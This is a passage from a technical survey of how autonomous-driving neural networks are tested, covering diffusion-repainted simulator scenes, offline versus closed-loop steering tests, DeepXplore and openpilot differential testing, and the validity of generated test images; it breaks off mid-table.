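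Finding f* would be hard anyway. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) point out that images in a closed loop have no labels, because each one depends on the network's earlier outputs. If the network let the car drift 40 centimetres to the left two seconds ago, the next image shows the road from a position where nobody recorded a human driver's steering.

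In the earlier example of a van parked half in the lane, the network that steers 6° left passes because the car gets around the van, and the one that steers 1° left fails because the car hits it. The tester doesn't have to calculate the 6°, but still has to judge where to set the limit D. Ul Haq and colleagues allowed about 1 metre, but a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane touches the line when it is 0.85 metres off centre.

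### Repainting every frame

A simulator can show only the conditions its developers built, and a network trained on real roads can steer less accurately on simulated images. When Ul Haq and colleagues compared 92 simulated drives with similar stretches of real video, Chauffeur's average steering error differed by more than 2.5° in a third of the pairs, and in all of them it was larger on the simulated images.

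Two of DILLEMA's developers worked on a way to add new conditions without rebuilding the simulator. Baresi, Hu and colleagues, in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, a paper for the 2025 ICSE software engineering conference, leave the physics and the road to the simulator and change only what the network sees:

1. The simulator draws the view from the car and pauses.
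2. A generative model repaints the view, for example as a desert or a forest.
3. A segmentation network checks that the road is still in the same place.
4. The driving network steers from the repainted image, and the simulator moves the car along its original road.

In the formula above, f(i(xₜ)) becomes f(τ(i(xₜ))), where τ is the repainting. The researchers compared three editing strategies based on diffusion models. Instruction-editing gives the diffusion model the image and a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting uses the simulator's map of the road as a mask, so the model repaints everything except the road. Inpainting with refinement starts the same way, then adds 50% noise to the whole picture and redraws it with an edge map as a guide. This blends the old road into the new scenery but can move the road.

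| Strategy | Images that passed the road check | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | about 52% | 0.9 seconds |
| Inpainting | over 99% | 1.2 seconds |
| Inpainting with refinement | about 88% | 2.2 seconds |

These models are slow and may render consecutive frames quite differently, turning a tree into a house within a fraction of a second. Baresi and colleagues therefore used distillation, training a small, fast model to imitate a large one. For each condition and strategy, they trained a CycleGAN, an image translator with a cycle loss like DeepRoad's, on 2,000 pairs of simulator images and diffusion images. Each CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per image and translates similar frames similarly.

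A test drive of 2,000 steps took 15.7 minutes without repainting, 16.0 minutes (2% longer) with the distilled generator, and 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models. The distilled generator's time excludes training, which took just over 150 GPU hours for 36 generators, or about four hours each. The method therefore saves time only if testers reuse each generator for many drives.

### Where the 600 failures came from

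Baresi and colleagues tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer network based on a vision transformer, all of which steer to keep a car in its lane. They chose nine conditions and sorted them by how much the repainted images differed from the networks' training images. Four networks, nine conditions and three strategies make 108 simulated drives, in which the cars left the lane 519 times and hit something 81 times:

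| Strategy | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

Repainting revealed about 20 times as many failures as the simulator's own conditions, which produced 31. But the simulator offers only different times of day, rain, snow and fog, so the 31 failures probably came from far fewer drives. If each network drove in five of these conditions, for example, the repainted scenes' 5.6 failures per drive would be three or four times the simulator's 1.6. Repainting also caused failures on more of the track, which the researchers divided into 40 sectors. The simulator's conditions caused failures in at most 17.5% of the sectors, whereas Epoch failed in 87.5% of them with the instruction-edited dust storm,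 forest and night scenes.

More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction-editing. The road check also rejected by far the most images from this strategy. People rated its pictures as the least realistic of the three strategies, and Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have misled the networks. The other two strategies produced 189 failures, which are more convincing evidence of faults and still six times the simulator's total.

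Retraining provided some evidence that the faults were real. After the researchers trained the networks further on a mixture of original and repainted images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35.2% on average. However, there were only 31 failures before retraining, and some of the reduction may have come from the additional training rather than the new scenery.

### When the picture and the simulated road disagree

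If the simulated road is straight but the repainted one bends to the left, a network that follows the picture steers left, the simulated car leaves the lane, and the test records a failure. The label problem remains in a new form, because the tester no longer assumes that the original steering angle is correct for the new picture but still assumes that the picture shows the same road as the simulator.

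To prevent such false alarms, Baresi and colleagues compared the road areas in the original and repainted images. A segmentation network marks the road in both, and a similarity score from 0 to 1 measures how well the two areas match. They set the minimum score at 0.9 after comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. In one example, a straight road that the model had turned to the left scored 0.73, so the check rejected it.

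They then asked people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of images, half of which the check had accepted. At least two thirds of the raters agreed on 87 of the pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

The published false positive rate of 3% counts 3 false positives out of all 87 pairs. A tester needs to know what share of the accepted images are wrong, which is 3 out of 51, or 6% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 16%). The table omits the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, although a slight bend is the kind of change people might disagree about.

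The similarity score could easily miss a gentle bend. Most of the road's pixels lie just in front of the car, where a straight road and a curved one look almost the same. For example, a camera with a 90° view might be mounted 1.5 metres above a road 8 metres wide and produce a picture 320 pixels wide, with the horizon 100 rows above the bottom edge. If the generator turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the two road areas still overlap with an IoU of about 0.95. If the score works like IoU, the check would accept this image, although the correct front-wheel angle has changed by 1.6°.

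The harm depends on how long the error lasts. At 30 km/h, a false bend that appears for a twentieth of a second moves the car off its line by about a millimetre, and the next image lets the network correct its course. If the bend stays in the picture for two seconds, the car ends up about 1.4 metres off. A distilled generator that repaints frames consistently removes harmless flicker, but it may also repeat its mistakes from frame to frame, which can make a false bend last long enough to cause a failure.

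The human check also covered only the diffusion models' images. Inpainting uses a mask that keeps the road's pixels unchanged, but a CycleGAN trained on the inpainted images redraws the whole picture, including the road. Baresi and colleagues selected each CycleGAN's best version by FID, which can stay low even if every bend changes direction. The road check can still reject a CycleGAN's image, but trying again would not help as it can with a diffusion model, because a CycleGAN normally produces the same output for the same input.

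When a car was near the edge of the road, Wayve's earlier translator sometimes redrew the view as if the car were closer to the middle. In a closed-loop test, the network would then have no visual cue to steer back, and the simulator would count leaving the road as the network's failure. A survey of repainted images from ordinary driving would contain few such views.

The simulated grip may also not match the picture. Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because a slippery road might require different steering, but they kept "winter". If a generator covers the road with snow, the simulated tyres still grip as if it were dry. A network that slows down for the snow still passes the lane test, so the test raises no false alarm. But a network that takes a snowy bend at full speed would also pass, so the test would miss that fault.

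### Red lights in a simulated city

Baresi and colleagues also tried the method in CARLA, a more detailed simulator with traffic. They tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines images from three cameras with laser measurements. CoCoMEGA's developers had used the same system. In ten scenarios with CARLA's default conditions, InterFuser committed no violations. With the scenery repainted, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, and its average driving score fell from 84.3 to 69.7 out of 100. Repainting three larger images per step increased the test time by 20%.

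The repainted tests covered nine conditions, so they probably included many more drives than the default tests. If InterFuser drove each scenario once in each condition, the 28 violations came from 90 drives. At that rate, ten default drives would have produced about three violations, so finding none is suggestive but could be luck.

The road check also does not cover the colour of traffic lights, which could affect the number of red-light violations. For CARLA, the researchers extended the check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, but a segmentation network marks only where a light is. An image could still pass if the generator turned a red light green or made it too dim to read. InterFuser would then drive on, consistent with the picture, and CARLA would record a violation. Comparing each light's colour before and after repainting would show how many of the 25 violations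 happened this way.

### Painting from the simulator's label map

A simulator can also provide the correct answers for tests that don't involve a driving model. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* describes DESIGNATE, which tests networks that assign a class to every pixel. A search algorithm moves a car around a simulated neighbourhood, looking for varied views on which the network does badly. For each view, the GAN Pix2pixHD generates a realistic street image from the simulator's label map, which is also the expected answer.

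DESIGNATE therefore needs the painted image to match the map at every pixel, whereas Baresi and colleagues mainly needed the road to match. To filter out bad images, the researchers compared the tested network's scores on the simulator's image and the painted one. If the score on the painted image was more than 0.1 lower, they assumed the GAN had made a mistake, such as leaving out a car. Like DeepTest's filter, this rule can also discard genuine failures.

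In a quarter of the images DESIGNATE found, the network did not identify a single car pixel correctly. The filter kept these images only if the network also scored 0.1 or less on the simulator's version of the same scene, so the realistic painting did not cause these failures. Some may be serious, but an image needed only one car pixel to qualify, and the network would score zero if it missed a tiny, distant car that was the only one in the scene.

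Retraining the network on the painted images raised its median overlap score for cars on real photographs from 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.84 after retraining on TACTIC's images with altered weather. These scores do not show whether a car using the network would have driven any better.

### Whether steering error predicts bad driving

Frame-level tests would be a good substitute for closed-loop tests if networks with small steering errors also drove well. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks, measured their steering errors on stored images from CARLA, and then let them drive to destinations in a town they had not seen in training. The table shows how strongly each measure of error was correlated with the share of trips completed, ignoring the sign:

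| Measure of steering error | Images used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbances to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

Codevilla and colleagues calculated these correlations after removing the worse half of the results by each measure, which usually weakens a correlation. But they wanted to tell good networks apart, and the ordinary squared error was a poor guide for that. Two of their networks had similar errors, yet one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large mistake during a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

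The side cameras pointed 30° to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. A network's errors on these images show whether it can steer back on course. In a closed-loop drive, the car soon leaves the expert's line, which is a reason to prefer frame-level tests with shifted views and recalculated steering over tests that only change the weather.

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq and colleagues tested two networks in 50 simulated scenarios, both on stored images and while driving. The two kinds of test gave different verdicts in 44% of cases for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In each of those cases, the network passed on stored images and failed when it drove. Their later test of 90 scenarios showed much the same pattern.

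Their tolerance of 2.5° probably explains part of this. They wanted the steering error that would take a car 1 metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, a distance of 22.5 metres. Their figure fits a car that points 2.5° away from the lane and drives straight ahead, which ends up 22.5 × sin 2.5° = 0.98 metres off, but a steering error keeps turning the car. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase stay 2.5° off, the car is nearly 4 metres from its line after the same distance, and an error of only 0.6° is enough to take it 1 metre off. If the labels are front-wheel angles, as the researchers assumed, the frame-level test was therefore about four times too lenient for a steady error. This fits their example of a car that left its lane although no single error reached 1°.

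Stocco and colleagues repeated the 2019 study and came to a different conclusion. They objected that the original labels came from an autopilot that had driven a different path from the network, and that averaging over a whole drive hid the errors just before a failure. They looked only at the images leading up to each failure, matched each one to the most similar labelled image in the training data, and used that image's steering angle as the correct answer. With these changes, large steering errors and driving failures mostly occurred together, both in a simulator and with a small radio-controlled car.

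The two findings are compatible. Stocco and colleagues showed that a network makes measurable errors on the images it sees shortly before it fails. A tester can collect those images only by letting the network drive, and a recording of a good human driver contains few similar images.

### Driving in generated video

Baresi and colleagues kept the simulator's physics because they considered entirely generated worlds unreliable for testing, particularly when a collision occurs. Companies are nevertheless adopting such worlds. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model from Wayve that generates video for several cameras at once, based on the car's motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the road layout. Wayve designed the model's successor, GAIA-3, for evaluating driving systems. GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, according to the trade site EVMagz.

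Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, to produce camera images and laser measurements. Its engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the road and other traffic, or send the car along a different route from the one recorded. For example, they can replay a situation in which the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone first.

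The answer depends on how far the generated car moves in response to its controls, and on whether the other driver reacts as a person would. In an ordinary simulator, the physics determines exactly how far the car moves. In a generated world, the car may move less than commanded, as it did in comma.ai's world model. Suppose a world shows only 80% of each commanded movement, and the car counts as having left the lane when it is 1 metre off centre. When the commands add up to 1 metre, the picture shows the car only 0.8 metres off centre. The tester would record a failure based on the commands but a pass based on the picture, which is all the network received.

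Waymo reports that its model stays realistic on new routes where reconstructions of recorded scenes break down. It shows examples but gives no figures for how accurately the video follows the car's actions. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports Wayve's statements that results in GAIA-3 mirror real driving and that the number of synthetic tests it had to reject fell fivefold. James does not give the original rejection rate, so the drop could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

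Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. According to EVMagz, Wayve and the University of Warwick are investigating whether world models like GAIA-3 can support formal safety evaluation, through a project called DriveSafeSim.

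## Comparing driving models with each other: DeepXplore and openpilot

A tester who has neither a correct steering label nor a reliable simulator can still give the same image to several driving networks and look for disagreement. This is differential testing, which software engineers have long used on compilers and other programs that do the same job. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes it as a pseudo-oracle, a substitute for software that has no reference answer. For an image x and two networks a and b, the test is

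|fₐ(x) − f_b(x)| ≤ ε

The formula contains neither the old steering label nor the correct angle f*, so the tester can alter the image heavily, or take it from any video, without checking whether an old label is still correct.

In the earlier example of a van parked half in the lane, the three networks steered 6°, 1° and 12° to the left. With a tolerance of 3°, each network disagrees with the other two, so the test flags the image even though nobody has worked out that 6° is correct. The test does not show which network is right, and three networks that all steered 1° to the left would pass the test even though they would hit the van.

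If the safe steering angles for an image span w degrees, two networks that both steer safely can disagree by up to w. Only a larger disagreement proves that at least one of them is unsafe. On an open road w is small, but at junctions and around obstacles it can be much larger than a typical tolerance.

### How DeepXplore searches for disagreement

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied differential testing to neural networks for five tasks, including steering. Their tool alters an image until the networks disagree. It is easiest to explain for image classifiers. Suppose three networks all classify a picture as a car. DeepXplore picks one of them, network j, and changes the pixels to increase

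Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to the class c, in this case "car". The sum rises when the other two networks assign "car" a higher probability, and the next term rises when network j assigns it a lower one. The last term is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, so increasing it raises neuron coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three aims. DeepXplore calculates how each pixel affects the total, changes the image slightly to increase the total, and repeats until network j gives a different answer.

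A steering network outputs an angle rather than a class, so the natural equivalent is to push one network's angle to the left and the others' to the right. Pei and colleagues describe the resulting disagreements as one network turning left while another turns right, but do not say how many degrees must separate them. Direction alone is a poor criterion because it would flag two networks that steer 0.2° left and 0.2° right on a straight road, a difference with almost no effect. It would also miss the networks that steered 1° and 12° left of the parked van, which were both wrong.

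To keep the images realistic, Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change:

- **Lighting:** every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount.
- **One rectangle:** the search may alter only the pixels inside a small rectangle, as if something covered part of the camera.
- **Small black patches:** the search may darken several tiny squares, as if there were dirt on the lens.

These limits do not guarantee that the road stays visible. The only limit DeepXplore describes on the size of a lighting change is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. Thirteen steps of 10 units each darken every pixel by about half the full range. Differential testing does not need the old steering label, but it still needs a valid image, because we can learn little about either network from a disagreement about an almost black picture.

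### What DeepXplore found

The three steering networks were all versions of DAVE-2. Starting from 2,000 road images for each network and using only lighting changes, DeepXplore found these disagreements:

| Network | Design | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | Copies NVIDIA's design | 1,720 |
| DAVE-norminit | Drops one normalisation layer and normalises the starting weights | 1,866 |
| DAVE-dropout | Has fewer layers, plus dropout, which switches off random neurons during training | 1,930 |

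Pei and colleagues count all of these as erroneous behaviours. In one example, a network steers correctly to the left but turns right into a guardrail when the picture is slightly darker. That is clearly a fault, but the totals do not show how many of the others were as serious. The search succeeds on 86% to 97% of ordinary images, so it may be finding many small differences around 0°. The researchers warn that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of test quality, since tiny changes to one image can produce many more disagreements with the same cause.

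The networks' listed accuracies, 99.91% to 99.96%, are 1 minus the mean squared error, not the share of correct answers. If the labels are steering-wheel angles in radians, a network with a typical error of 0.2, or about 11°, would still score 96%.

These counts are now mainly of historical interest because the networks had at most 1,560 neurons and output a single steering angle, whereas many current models output a path. The method of comparing networks is still relevant, and the objection that they may make the same mistakes still applies.

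Pei and colleagues thought it unlikely that all the networks would make the same mistake, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. If three networks each failed on a random 5% of images, all three would fail together on only 1 image in 8,000. But the three steering networks they tested had similar designs and were trained on the same Udacity recordings. If those recordings contain no pedestrians on the road, all three networks may fail to respond to a pedestrian, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the mistake.

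In an experiment with handwritten digits, DeepXplore took more steps to find disagreements between two small networks when their training sets were more alike. When the sets differed by a single image out of 60,000, it found none within 1,000 steps. With 100 different images it needed 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 it needed 257.

Finding a suitable second network can also be difficult. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, therefore compared one image classifier's answers before and after a change, much as DeepRoad does for steering. This again assumes that the correct answer stays the same, so they kept the changes too small to see. They checked all 366 altered images and found none whose content had changed. Adding a van to a road is too visible a change for this method, but two separate networks can still be compared on the altered image.

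### Two networks at a fork

Suppose a road splits around a concrete barrier, and either branch requires 4° of steering. The networks receive only the image, without a route command, and the tolerance is 3°.

| Network A | Network B | Verdict | What the cars would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° left | 4° right | Disagreement | Both take a safe branch |
| Straight ahead | Straight ahead | Agreement | Both hit the barrier |
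| 4° left | Straight ahead | Disagreement | B hits the barrier |

Only the last verdict is useful. Raising the tolerance above 8° would remove the false alarm in the top row, but the test would then miss the fault in the bottom row too.

Shared training data makes the agreement in the middle row quite plausible. Suppose half the drivers in the recordings went left and half went right, with labels of −4° and +4°. A network that outputs ŝ for this view has an average squared error of

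½(ŝ + 4)² + ½(ŝ − 4)² = ŝ² + 16

The error is smallest at ŝ = 0, so training rewards both networks for steering straight at the barrier. A route command would largely fix this.

The fork also shows why voting is a risky way to produce new steering labels. Pei and colleagues labelled altered digits for retraining by majority vote, which works when most networks recognise the digit. For steering, the obvious substitute is to average the angles, but averaging 4° left and 4° right again sends the car straight into the barrier.

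Comparing models from different teams reduces the risk of shared mistakes if the teams used different data. *PCLA* (2025) presents software that makes such comparisons easier in the CARLA simulator. The software includes nine pretrained driving agents from a public competition, and a tester can swap one for another in the same scenario.

### Five versions of openpilot

Successive versions of one product are easier to obtain than independent models. Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum (2025), in *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs*, compared five versions of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, on three existing image datasets. Two of these researchers had also developed semantic image fuzzing, which depended on costly pixel labels. Comparing versions required no correct answers, so the team could use footage that others had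 collected for another purpose.

Several outputs may be acceptable for one image, so the DiffTest4AV framework does not treat every difference between versions as a failure. It first uses statistical analysis to pick out meaningful differences, then assesses how severe each one is and checks whether it persists over a sequence of images.

As with the false bends in repainted scenery, a steering error in one frame barely moves the car, but one that lasts for a second or two can take it out of its lane. A filter that keeps only lasting differences would therefore discard the harmless errors. It still does not replace a closed-loop test, because recorded images do not change with any version's steering.

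Woodlief and colleagues report that the framework detected severe, long-lasting failures with high statistical confidence. This is stronger evidence of a real problem than DeepXplore's counts, because openpilot drives real cars and the images did not come from a search designed to make the versions disagree. However, the version that disagrees with the others may not be the one at fault, since a new version may brake for a hazard that the four older ones ignore. All five may also share a fault, because the same company developed them.

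If footage comes from another car whose camera or mounting differs from what openpilot is designed for, the versions may give different outputs because the view is unfamiliar rather than because they handle the road differently. The outputs may also need converting. In earlier openpilot models, separate software turned a planned path into a curvature, while a later model outputs the curvature directly. A tester who compares such models has to compare the steering that would reach the car.

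*Arguing Machines* (2017) compares two independently developed systems in the same way while a car is driving. When they differ by more than a fixed threshold, a human supervisor has to resolve the disagreement. A lower threshold catches more errors but requires more human attention. A tester with thousands of hours of video faces the same tradeoff.

### When one version breaks a relation and another does not

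A large difference in steering or speed may not affect safety, so Yousefizadeh and colleagues combined differential testing with metamorphic relations in a tool called CoCoMagic, which builds on CoCoMEGA. CoCoMagic looks for scenes in which one version of a driving system breaks a relation much more severely than another.

CoCoMagic searches by co-evolving two populations, one of source scenes and one of alterations, such as an added pedestrian or a change of weather. It pairs scenes with alterations, runs both versions of the driving system on each pair, and scores the pair by the difference in how badly the two versions break the relation. The best scenes and alterations then produce the next generation through recombination and random changes.

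The constraints keep the search close to ordinary driving. The first scenes come from data on real operation, and the score includes a penalty for moving too far from observed conditions. The RuleFit algorithm then summarises the results as if-then rules, from which a developer might learn that the new version brakes less for pedestrians in the rain. In tests with Interfuser in CARLA, CoCoMagic found a larger number of distinct, severe differences than the simpler search methods in the comparison.

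Comparing violations makes a badly chosen relation less harmful. Take RMT's rule that a car should slow down by at least 30% when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. If a version slows down by s%, its violation is 30 − s percentage points, or zero if s is 30 or more. When the old and new versions both fall short, the difference between their violations is

(30 − s_new) − (30 − s_old) = s_old − s_new

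The 30 cancels out. The tester may have chosen a figure that is far too high, but as long as both versions miss it, the comparison depends only on how differently they behave. The cancellation fails when one version meets the requirement, as these invented cases show:

| Scene | Correct slowdown | Old version | New version | Difference in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian far from the road | 0% | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
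| Pedestrian about to cross | 35% | 35% | 5% | 25 points |
| Pedestrian about to cross | 35% | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Pedestrian behind a fence | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |

For the pedestrian far from the road, an ordinary metamorphic test would report two false alarms, while CoCoMagic would give a score of only 1 point. CoCoMagic would give a high score if only the new version failed to brake for the person about to cross. But when both versions fail to brake for that person, their outputs are the same as for the distant pedestrian, so the score is again only 1 point and the comparison hides the shared fault.

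The pedestrian behind the fence causes a different error. The old version satisfies the rule by braking unnecessarily, while the new version violates the rule by correctly keeping its speed. The largest difference in the table would make this improvement look like a fault. A developer deciding whether to release an update should check that the rule applies to the scene before treating the new version as worse.

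Chance can also produce a difference between versions. A driving system may pass a simulated scenario on one run and fail it on the next. To address this, *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts tests for the planning module, which chooses the car's path, and runs them separately from the rest of the system. These tests reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%. Without such a method, a tester should run each version several times on the same scene. If the old version's braking ranges from 10% to 35% across runs, a single run in which the new version brakes by 12% is no evidence that the update made it worse.

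## Setting up an oracle and auditing its alarms

Comparing two versions of a driving system does not show which one is right, so sooner or later the tester needs an expected answer. For a new kind of scene change, a tester can work through six steps, the first five before any driving network sees an image:

1. Name the physical event that the edit stands for.
2. Choose an oracle: an invariance relation, an expected-change relation, a recalculated answer or a closed-loop drive.
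3. Write down the conditions under which it applies.
4. Set the tolerance from the differences between human drivers.
5. Check that the finished images show the planned scene.
6. Run the test, then audit a random sample of its alarms and another of its passes.

### A van at the edge of the lane

"Add a van" is ambiguous, because the van could be moving, parked in the lane or parked beside it. Suppose it is parked 32 metres ahead, with its left side 0.6 metres inside the right-hand edge of the lane. The road is straight and the lane is 3.5 metres wide. The test car is 1.8 metres wide and drives in the middle at 50 km/h. If it keeps going straight, it will pass the van with a gap of only 25 centimetres.

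To leave a gap of 1 metre, the car has to move 0.75 metres to the left, and it stays 10 centimetres inside its lane. An invariance relation is therefore wrong here, although it would be right for a van at least 15 centimetres outside the lane. An expected-change relation ("steer further left") is correct but weak, because a change of a tenth of a degree satisfies it. A recalculated answer is stricter. Pure pursuit with Pomerleau's look-ahead of 2.3 seconds, or 32 metres at this speed, gives a front-wheel angle of arctan(2 × 2.8 × 0.75 / 32²), which is about 0.24°, or 3.5° at the steering wheel. A closed-loop test doesn't need an angle and can instead require a gap of half a metre and no contact with the left line.

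The recalculated answer holds only near this speed and distance, on a straight road with no oncoming vehicle close to the line. With the van 60 metres away, a driver could reasonably keep going straight for another second. If the network also controls speed, braking is a second correct answer. Stopping 1 metre short of the van requires a deceleration of 3.1 m/s², by the formula that Theodoridis and colleagues used.

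The tolerance should reflect how much competent drivers differ in the same situation, rather than the network's own error, which DeepTest uses. The measurements Pomerleau cited of human drivers 1 metre off their line offer a rough starting point. If drivers steer in proportion to the distance, a move of 0.75 metres corresponds to 1.5° to 3.5° at the steering wheel. The tester could then expect 2.5° to the left, with a tolerance of 1°.

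Those drivers were returning to a line, so it would be better to record people as they pass a real van, but this requires many drivers. The range between the lowest and highest steering angles from 20 drivers has only about a 26% chance of including the angles of at least 95% of all drivers. Raising that chance to 95% takes 93 drivers.

| Network's answer | Old label, 0° ± 3° | New answer, 2.5° left ± 1° | Gap at the van if the car holds this angle |
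|---|---|---|---|
| 3° right | pass | fail | none, the car hits the van |
| 0° | pass | fail | 0.25 m |
| 2.5° left | pass | pass | 0.78 m |
| 6° left | fail | fail | 1.5 m, but the car crosses the left line |

Two of the failures under the new answer are doubtful. A network that outputs 0° could start steering half a second later, when 1.9° would still leave a half-metre gap. One that outputs 6° might straighten up before it reaches the line. A closed-loop drive can settle both cases.

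These angles are also smaller than ordinary steering errors, such as the 7.2° on Finnish roads. The tester should therefore apply the 2.5° to the change between the two outputs, f(τ(i)) − f(i).

### Checking the finished image

With a focal length of 600 pixels, 1 metre at a distance of 32 metres is about 19 pixels wide, so the van should cover 11 pixels of the lane. If a generator draws it 14 pixels too far to the right, the van is outside the lane and the correct steering change is 0° again, so the tester has to measure the overlap in the finished image. The tester can also paste the same van well away from the road as a control. If the steering then changes by a degree or more, the network is reacting to the edit itself, and a 1° tolerance is of little use.

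Fog or darkness can leave the van in the right place but make it too faint to see. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set limits for such changes by experiment. About 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each picture contained a car. The researchers tested eight alterations, including frost, blur and changes in contrast, using 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. They scored the visible damage from 0 to 1 and looked for the score at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals.

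For frost, that point was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the tiny CIFAR-10 images, so testers need to measure the limit on their own kind of image. They also need enough participants, because with too few they can miss a real drop in accuracy and set the limit too high. Testers can use the damage score for changes such as blur and noise, but not to set a limit for an added object.

Hu and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a car, which is easier than deciding how to steer past one. A driver might see a car in the fog without knowing whether it is in the lane. For a steering test, researchers could ask drivers whether they would move over, and stop adding fog once the answers differ from those for the clear image.

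### How often generators change the answer

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five tools that alter or generate images until a classifier gets them wrong. Every image in their study was therefore an alarm. They asked 220 people what the images showed, with two people judging each one, and left out images on which the two disagreed about validity. An image was valid if people could assign it to any class in the task, such as any digit. Whether it still had its original label was a separate question. Averaged over the tools, the results were:

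| Images | Valid | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 79% |
| Photographed house numbers | 81% | 38% |
| ImageNet photographs | 88% | 93% |

On house numbers, about 60% of the alarms on valid images were false. One tool, Sinvad, started from the digit 5. People judged 90% of its house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. The rest had become other readable digits, just as a road image can still look believable after a van in it slides out of the lane.

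The researchers also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a network trained to compress and rebuild images like those in the training data, and rejects any image that the network rebuilds badly. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time, but most of that agreement was on valid images. By the published counts, people found 95 images invalid, and SelfOracle, the more accurate validator, rejected 29 of them. All 29 were black-and-white house numbers from one tool. SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images in that set, including 46 that people considered valid, and accepted all 65 invalid images from the other tools. A validator like this would probably accept an image with a van in the wrong place.

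More recent figures should be read with the same care. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that first alters the parts of an input that most influence a network. People judged about 90% of its failure-causing images valid, and about 70% kept their label, but these were images of handwritten digits. The researchers also tested lane keeping by bending simulated roads until a DAVE-2 network drove off them, which it eventually did on up to 95% of the roads.

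Chen and colleagues rejected those roads only if they crossed themselves, left a fixed square, or started and ended at the same point. No person or software checked whether the remaining roads were reasonable, so a bend could be too sharp for any driver at that speed. Testers can check for this by first driving each road with a simple controller that knows the road's exact shape. They can do the same for a scene with a van, and discard the scene if the controller crashes too.

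### What provable validity covers

*Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) gives a mathematical argument for validity. Its tool, DeepWalk, is based on the assumption that realistic images form a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. DeepWalk approximates this surface with a GAN, locates a source image on it, and moves to other positions to make new images.

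They define validity, α, as the share of generated images that lie on the manifold. Their theorem says that α rises if the tool discards the images that change most when their position changes slightly. If it discards a share τ of all images, and p is the share of all images that are both discarded and off the manifold, the new validity is

α′ = (α − τ + p) / (1 − τ)

Suppose 90% of the images are on the manifold and the tool discards 5% of all images, two fifths of them off the manifold. Validity then rises to (0.90 − 0.05 + 0.02) / 0.95, or 91.6%. In the experiments, DeepWalk discarded less than 1% of the images, which could raise a validity of 90% to 90.9% at most. The theorem proves that validity improves but doesn't guarantee that it is high. It also relies on earlier findings that the discarded images are off the manifold more often than average.

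The theorem does not cover the steering label either. DeepWalk can move from a realistic left-hand bend to a realistic right-hand one. Yuan and colleagues expected the correct steering to change, so they compared three versions of DAVE-2 with each other, as in DeepXplore, and found 15,547 disagreements in six hours.

### How many alarms are real

A few badly edited images can cause most of the alarms if the network is good. In the harmless version of the van test, the van is outside the lane and the expected steering change is 0°. Suppose 900 of 1,000 edited images match this plan, but in the other 100 the generator lets the van stick out into the lane. The network steers wrongly on 2% of the 900, which gives 18 true alarms. It correctly steers around the van in half of the 100, which gives 50 false alarms. Only 18 of the 68 alarms, or 26%, are real.

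Let v be the share of images that keep the label, p the network's fault rate on those images, and q the share of the remaining images that trigger an alarm. The share of real alarms is then

vp / (vp + (1 − v)q)

With q fixed at 50%, it changes as follows:

| Images that keep the label | Fault rate 0.5% | Fault rate 2% | Fault rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 14% | 44% |
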